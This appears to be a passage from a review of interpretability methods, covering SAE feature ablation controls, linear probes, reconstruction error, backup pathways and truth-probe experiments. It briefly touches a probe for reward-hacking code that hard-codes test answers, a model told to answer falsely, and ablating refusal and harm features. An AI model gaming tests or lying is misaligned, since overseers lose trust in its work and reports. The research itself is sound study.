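Almost any change to a network can alter its output, so researchers compare the effect of changing the chosen features with that of changing random ones. This comparison mattered a great deal for hallucination neurons, because turning off random neurons also changed accuracy.

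A random control is easy to get wrong with SAE features because most are inactive on any given token, and setting an inactive feature to zero does nothing. Sixteen features drawn at random from a dictionary of 16,384 may all be inactive, in which case the control makes no edit. Two remedies are to draw only from features that are active on the same inputs and to match the size of the edit. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of an image model, compares each ablation with a random change of the same size at the same position. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) uses random directions as the control for steering.

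### Effects on the probe and effects on the model

A well-controlled experiment can still measure the wrong output. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) trained linear probes to recognise relations between words, such as opposites. In Llama 3.1 8B, they set the 256 SAE features with the largest probe weights to zero. The probe then stopped recognising 62 per cent of the pairs of opposites, while zeroing random sets of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect.

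This result follows largely from how a linear probe works. Setting feature j to zero changes the probe's score by exactly −β_j·x_j, so removing active features with large weights must change the score. The calculation does not involve the language model's own output, so Diera and Scherp limit their causal claims to the probe. Testing whether the features affect the model's decision requires removing them, letting the model finish its computation, and reading its answer.

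### Signals that the SAE misses

A sparse autoencoder reproduces activations imperfectly, and the part it misses can affect the classifier's decision. If researchers replace the original activations with an edited reconstruction, they remove this reconstruction error as well as the feature. They can isolate the feature's effect by comparing the edited reconstruction with an unedited one, or by subtracting only the feature's contribution from the original activations.

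Neither approach helps if the signal lies mostly in the SAE's reconstruction error. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found such a case with a probe that detects programs that cheat by hard-coding the answers to visible tests. The reconstruction preserved only 26 per cent of the probe's margin, and the rest was in the error. Removing the SAE features most aligned with the probe flipped about a third of its predictions on the reconstruction, but almost none on the original activations. A failed ablation there would be weak evidence about the model, because the candidate features did not include most of the signal.

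### Edits that create unnatural states

An edit can also succeed for the wrong reason. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. Its network assigns an input to class A if the sum of three hidden units is positive, and each unit outputs zero or a positive number. Natural inputs from class A activate either the first or the second unit. No natural input from either class activates the third.

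Suppose a researcher takes an input from class B and adds the average difference between the two classes to it. The total rises above zero, so the network switches to class A. For one of the two class B inputs in the example, the whole increase comes from the third unit, so the edit changes the decision through a route that the network never uses on its own. For the other input, the increase comes from the first unit, which is a route the network does use on its own. The researcher can't tell the two cases apart from the output alone.

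Grant and colleagues found that three common kinds of intervention, including SAE reconstruction, all moved activations away from their natural distribution. This need not be harmful, since the difference may not affect later layers. However, an edit that seems harmless in one context can change the answer in another. Smaller edits reduce this risk but don't remove it. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) notes that steering can have different effects on different prompts and sometimes moves the output in the opposite direction from the one intended, so results should also hold across many inputs.

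### Backup pathways and counterweights

When removing part of a network has no effect, another part may be doing the same job. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examines this in GPT-2 Small, which has 144 attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information between tokens. Earlier research had identified three main heads and eight backups for one well-studied task. Ranking the heads by the effect of removing each one alone barely distinguished the backups from the other heads (AUROC 0.60). Ranking them by how much that effect grew after the main heads were removed raised the AUROC to 0.94.

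Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found a similar pattern with three SAE features. Suppressing any one of them left the model's answers to unrelated tasks intact, but suppressing all three at the same strength replaced those answers with placeholder text.

Sparse selection makes this problem worse. If a network contains two near-duplicate neurons that both drive refusal, the lasso tends to keep one and drop the other. A researcher who then ablates only the selected neuron leaves its duplicate in place, so the model may keep refusing. In that case, the selected neuron would look like a mere correlate of refusal even though it helps cause it. Ablating the whole group of similar neurons would be a fairer test.

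Ahmad and colleagues describe another way in which ablation can understate a feature's importance. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found one or two neurons that carried much of the decision about whether a statement was true. Giving these neurons the values from the opposite statement lowered the total margin by 53 to 57 per cent. Of 81 later directions that these neurons could influence, 52 pushed the margin the other way, in proportion to the neurons' signal. The researchers call them counterweights. (They had looked for directions linked to words such as "true" and "false", so the share may differ elsewhere.)

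Suppose a neuron adds 10 to the margin and its counterweights subtract 4. Removing the neuron's signal also removes that subtraction, so the margin falls by only 6. Ranking neurons by this net effect may therefore produce a different order than ranking them by their own contributions.

The same study offers some support for predictive rankings. The main neurons first drew the researchers' attention because they separated true from false statements most sharply, and interventions then confirmed that they mattered. But the researchers kept only pairs that the model judged correctly, so the label and the model's decision were always the same. A neuron that tracked the truth of a statement therefore also tracked the answer the model was about to give.

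### Probe weights and causal effects for sentiment

Xie and Al-Moubayed tested whether the weights of an L1 probe match the effects of interventions. They used sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative, and a 32,768-feature SAE for GPT-2 Small. Sentiment is a stand-in for a safety label, and GPT-2 Small has no safety training. The design would need little change to use harmful-or-harmless labels.

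The probe was an L1 logistic regression on all the SAE features at the last token. It classified 76 per cent of validation sentences correctly and kept about 1,400 features. From these, Xie and Al-Moubayed took the 116 that were active on at least 5 per cent of sentences. They raised each feature's activation in turn, by an amount proportional to its usual level, and measured how this changed the difference between GPT-2's next-word logits ("wonderful" minus "awful").

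They then compared these effects with two rankings of the features, one by the probe's weights and the other by Shapley values averaged over 2,000 sentences. The table gives Spearman rank correlations, which are 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The first column measures whether features with larger scores have larger effects, ignoring signs. The second column includes the signs.

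| Ranking | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with signed effect |
|---|---|---|
| Probe weights | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Shapley values | 0.26 | −0.05 |

The correlations of 0.41 and 0.26 remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and the other two were indistinguishable from zero. If scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.10 means that about 53 of every 100 pairs of features are in the right order, compared with 50 for guessing and about 64 for a correlation of 0.41. The probe's weights were therefore moderately useful for predicting which way a feature would push the model, but nearly useless for predicting which features would push it hardest.

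Sampling noise is a simpler explanation for the Shapley result than a failure to capture direction. For a linear probe, a feature's average Shapley value is its weight multiplied by the difference between its mean activation in the 2,000 test sentences and its mean in 100 background sentences. Both samples came from the same dataset, so this difference is mostly noise and its sign is close to random. Multiplying the weight by it therefore destroys the information about direction. The noise is also larger for features whose activations vary more, and the researchers steered features with larger activations by larger amounts. That alone could make the size of the Shapley values correlate with the size of the effects.

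Shapley values for single sentences don't have this problem, because they compare one sentence with the background. When Xie and Al-Moubayed ablated features that were active in a sentence, the values for that sentence had an average correlation of 0.14 with the signed effects, compared with −0.31 for the averaged values.

Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the comparison on ten random draws of 20 features, and none of the 80 resulting tests for the linear probe was significant after correction for multiple testing. This is only weak evidence against a correlation, because with 20 features even a true correlation of 0.4 would usually miss significance in a single uncorrected test. For the signed probe weights, the correlation averaged 0.32 over the ten draws, close to the figure for all 116 features.

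The measure of the model's behaviour was also noisy. When the researchers deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence, GPT-2's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" moved in the expected direction 77 per cent of the time. When they added a sentiment word to a neutral sentence, it did so 70 per cent of the time. This noise lowers every measured correlation, so the true correlations may be somewhat higher.

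All 116 features had nonzero weights, so the experiment compares selected features only with one another. It does not show whether features the L1 penalty kept have larger effects than those it dropped.

### A truth probe and the answers it predicts

Tiwari and colleagues compared sets of features on a decision closer to safety. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer incorrectly when asked whether factual statements were true. They studied a published probe that uses the model's activations to separate true statements from false ones, which it did with an AUROC of 0.98.

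The probe is a single direction in the activations rather than a sparse regression. Tiwari and colleagues rejected a logistic probe because its most heavily weighted features depended on the strength of the penalty. As they strengthened the penalty, training accuracy stayed at 98 per cent or more, but the Jaccard similarity between the logistic probe's top 30 features and those of the unpenalised fit fell from 0.62 to 0.07.

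One ranking of the 16,384 SAE features at one layer used the alignment between each feature's decoder direction and the probe. Another used the gradient of the model's margin between "True" and "False" with respect to each feature. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features. Chance would give fewer than one, so the rankings are related, but 88 of the 100 features most aligned with the probe were not among the 100 to which the output was most sensitive.

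The researchers then subtracted sets of features from the activations. Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13 per cent of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27 per cent. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6 per cent, and removing random features flipped 1 per cent. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the edits hadn't simply broken it.

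The gap between shared and probe-only features was smaller, at 12.2 against 8.5 per cent, when Tiwari and colleagues ranked features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. The random features hardly changed the probe's score, which suggests that most of them were inactive, so the 1 per cent is a weak control. The comparison between shared and probe-only features is stronger evidence, particularly because the features most aligned with the probe made up more than twice as much of the activations as the shared ones but flipped fewer answers.

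Removing the shared features took away evidence for "True" regardless of the statement, similar to how zeroing the neuron in the earlier example made both statements look false. In a test on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. These changes did not make the model more honest, and its accuracy fell from 40 to 33 per cent.

Removing more features sometimes had a smaller effect. The flip rate rose to 31 per cent with 96 shared features removed but fell to 10 per cent with all 126 removed, because the lowest-ranked ones pushed the margin in the opposite direction. Testing only the full list would therefore have greatly underestimated the effect of the top-ranked features.

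### What the L1-trained mask adds

The same study includes a test whose results partly support sparse selection. Ranking features by alignment with the probe does not account for how active they are. If w is the probe's direction and d_i is a feature's decoder direction, then c_i = w·d_i is the change in the probe's score per unit of the feature's activation. A feature with a large c_i contributes nothing if it is never active. This is a form of the units problem that affects lasso coefficients.

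Tiwari and colleagues therefore trained a mask that takes activations into account. It gives each feature a weight a_i between 0 and 1 and minimises

average of (m − Σ a_i f_i c_i)²/s² + 0.01·Σ a_i

where m is the probe's score for a statement, s is the standard deviation of that score, and f_i is the feature's activation. Since the weights cannot be negative, their sum is their L1 norm. The mask is in effect a lasso whose candidates are the features' contributions to the probe's score. The table compares its top 16 features with other sets of 16 and with removing the probe's whole direction.

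| Removed from the activations | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| Top features of the L1-trained mask | 17.6% |
| Features high on both rankings | 12.1% |
| Features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| Features with the largest gradients | 5.4% |
| Random features | 0.8% |
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% |

The mask's features had nearly as much effect as the whole direction, and only three of them were among the 16 most aligned with the probe. They also had more effect than the shared features, although the mask was trained without the model's answers or gradients. An L1 penalty can therefore pick out a small set of features with a real effect on the decision.

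However, the mask had an easier task than an ordinary sparse probe. It was fitted to the score of a probe whose direction was already known to affect the answers, so it only had to find the features that make up that direction. A regression on yes-or-no labels may instead find a direction that the model doesn't use. Much of the gain may also come from using the activations rather than from the L1 penalty. Ranking features by their average contribution, the typical size of f_i·c_i, would use the same information without an L1 fit, but Tiwari and colleagues don't report how well that works.

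### Features that predict wrong answers

In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) began with labels instead of an existing probe. They gave Gemma 3 1B and 4B multiple-choice questions from eight datasets and fitted L1 logistic regressions on SAE features to predict, among other things, whether the model would answer wrongly. In a separate check of how well SAE features predict errors, probes at the last prompt token had an average AUROC of 0.715 on test questions.

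Many features could predict errors for superficial reasons, such as the letter of the correct option or the wording of the prompt. The researchers varied the prompt template and the order of the options, and scored each feature on how strongly it depended on these and on the topic or text. They dropped any feature that scored in roughly the top fifth on any of these measures. This and other filters reduced 81,304 candidates to 2,205. From the best 300, they kept 55 whose decoder directions also pointed towards or away from the correct answer.

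They then edited one feature at a time, setting it to zero or to its mean, or raising it by one, two or four standard deviations. The controls were random features active on the test questions. The table gives the average absolute change in the margin between the correct answer and the strongest wrong one.

| Where the edit applied | Selected features | Random active features |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.158 | 0.135 |
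| Answer options | 0.216 | 0.159 |
| Last token of the prompt | 0.154 | 0.237 |

Across questions and options together, editing the selected features moved the margin by 0.187, compared with 0.146 for the random ones, a modest but statistically clear advantage. Adjusting for the size of the edit and other differences reduced the gap to 0.021, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.006 to 0.048. For the answer options alone, the interval still excluded zero. At the last token, where the model chooses its answer, the random features had the larger effect.

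Few edits changed an answer. When the model's original answer was wrong, 0.19 per cent of edits to the selected features in the question or options corrected it, compared with 0.06 per cent for random features. But across 41,280 edits, changing the selected features produced 35 corrections and 36 new errors, so these edits are not useful for repairing the model.

The direction of the effects was also unstable. When the prompt template or the order of the options changed, the selected features' effects were not detectably more consistent in direction than those of random features. If a feature caused errors, raising it should lower the margin regardless of the order of the options. Stronger steering had larger effects on average, but the effect grew steadily with strength for only about half of the feature-prompt combinations.

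Editing one feature at a time is a demanding test, because if a decision depends on many features, each may do little alone. The rarity of flips therefore doesn't show that the 55 features would have no effect as a group. Tiwari and colleagues removed 16 features at once and flipped about 12 per cent of answers with the shared set.

The filter may also have removed features that the model really uses. Nourbakhsh and colleagues compared their selection with an adapted version of HalluSAE, a published method for detecting hallucinations. At the last token, the HalluSAE features moved the margin by 1.76, about eleven times as much as the selected features did, but 95.5 per cent of them failed the artifact filter wherever the method used them. They were also active far more often than the selected features and didn't correct significantly more answers. A feature that tracks the letter of an option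 is a poor general sign of error, but the model has to produce a letter, so such a feature may well take part in the decision.

### Harm, refusal and the order of causes

More than one kind of feature can change a model's decision to refuse. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) report that two chat models have separate features for harm and refusal, and that the harm features affect the refusal features. Zhao, Huang and colleagues also found that models encode harm and refusal separately.

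Both groups of features can then affect whether the model refuses. But a sparse regression fitted to refusals could keep the refusal features and leave out the harm features that act on them, as in the earlier example of one neuron driving another.
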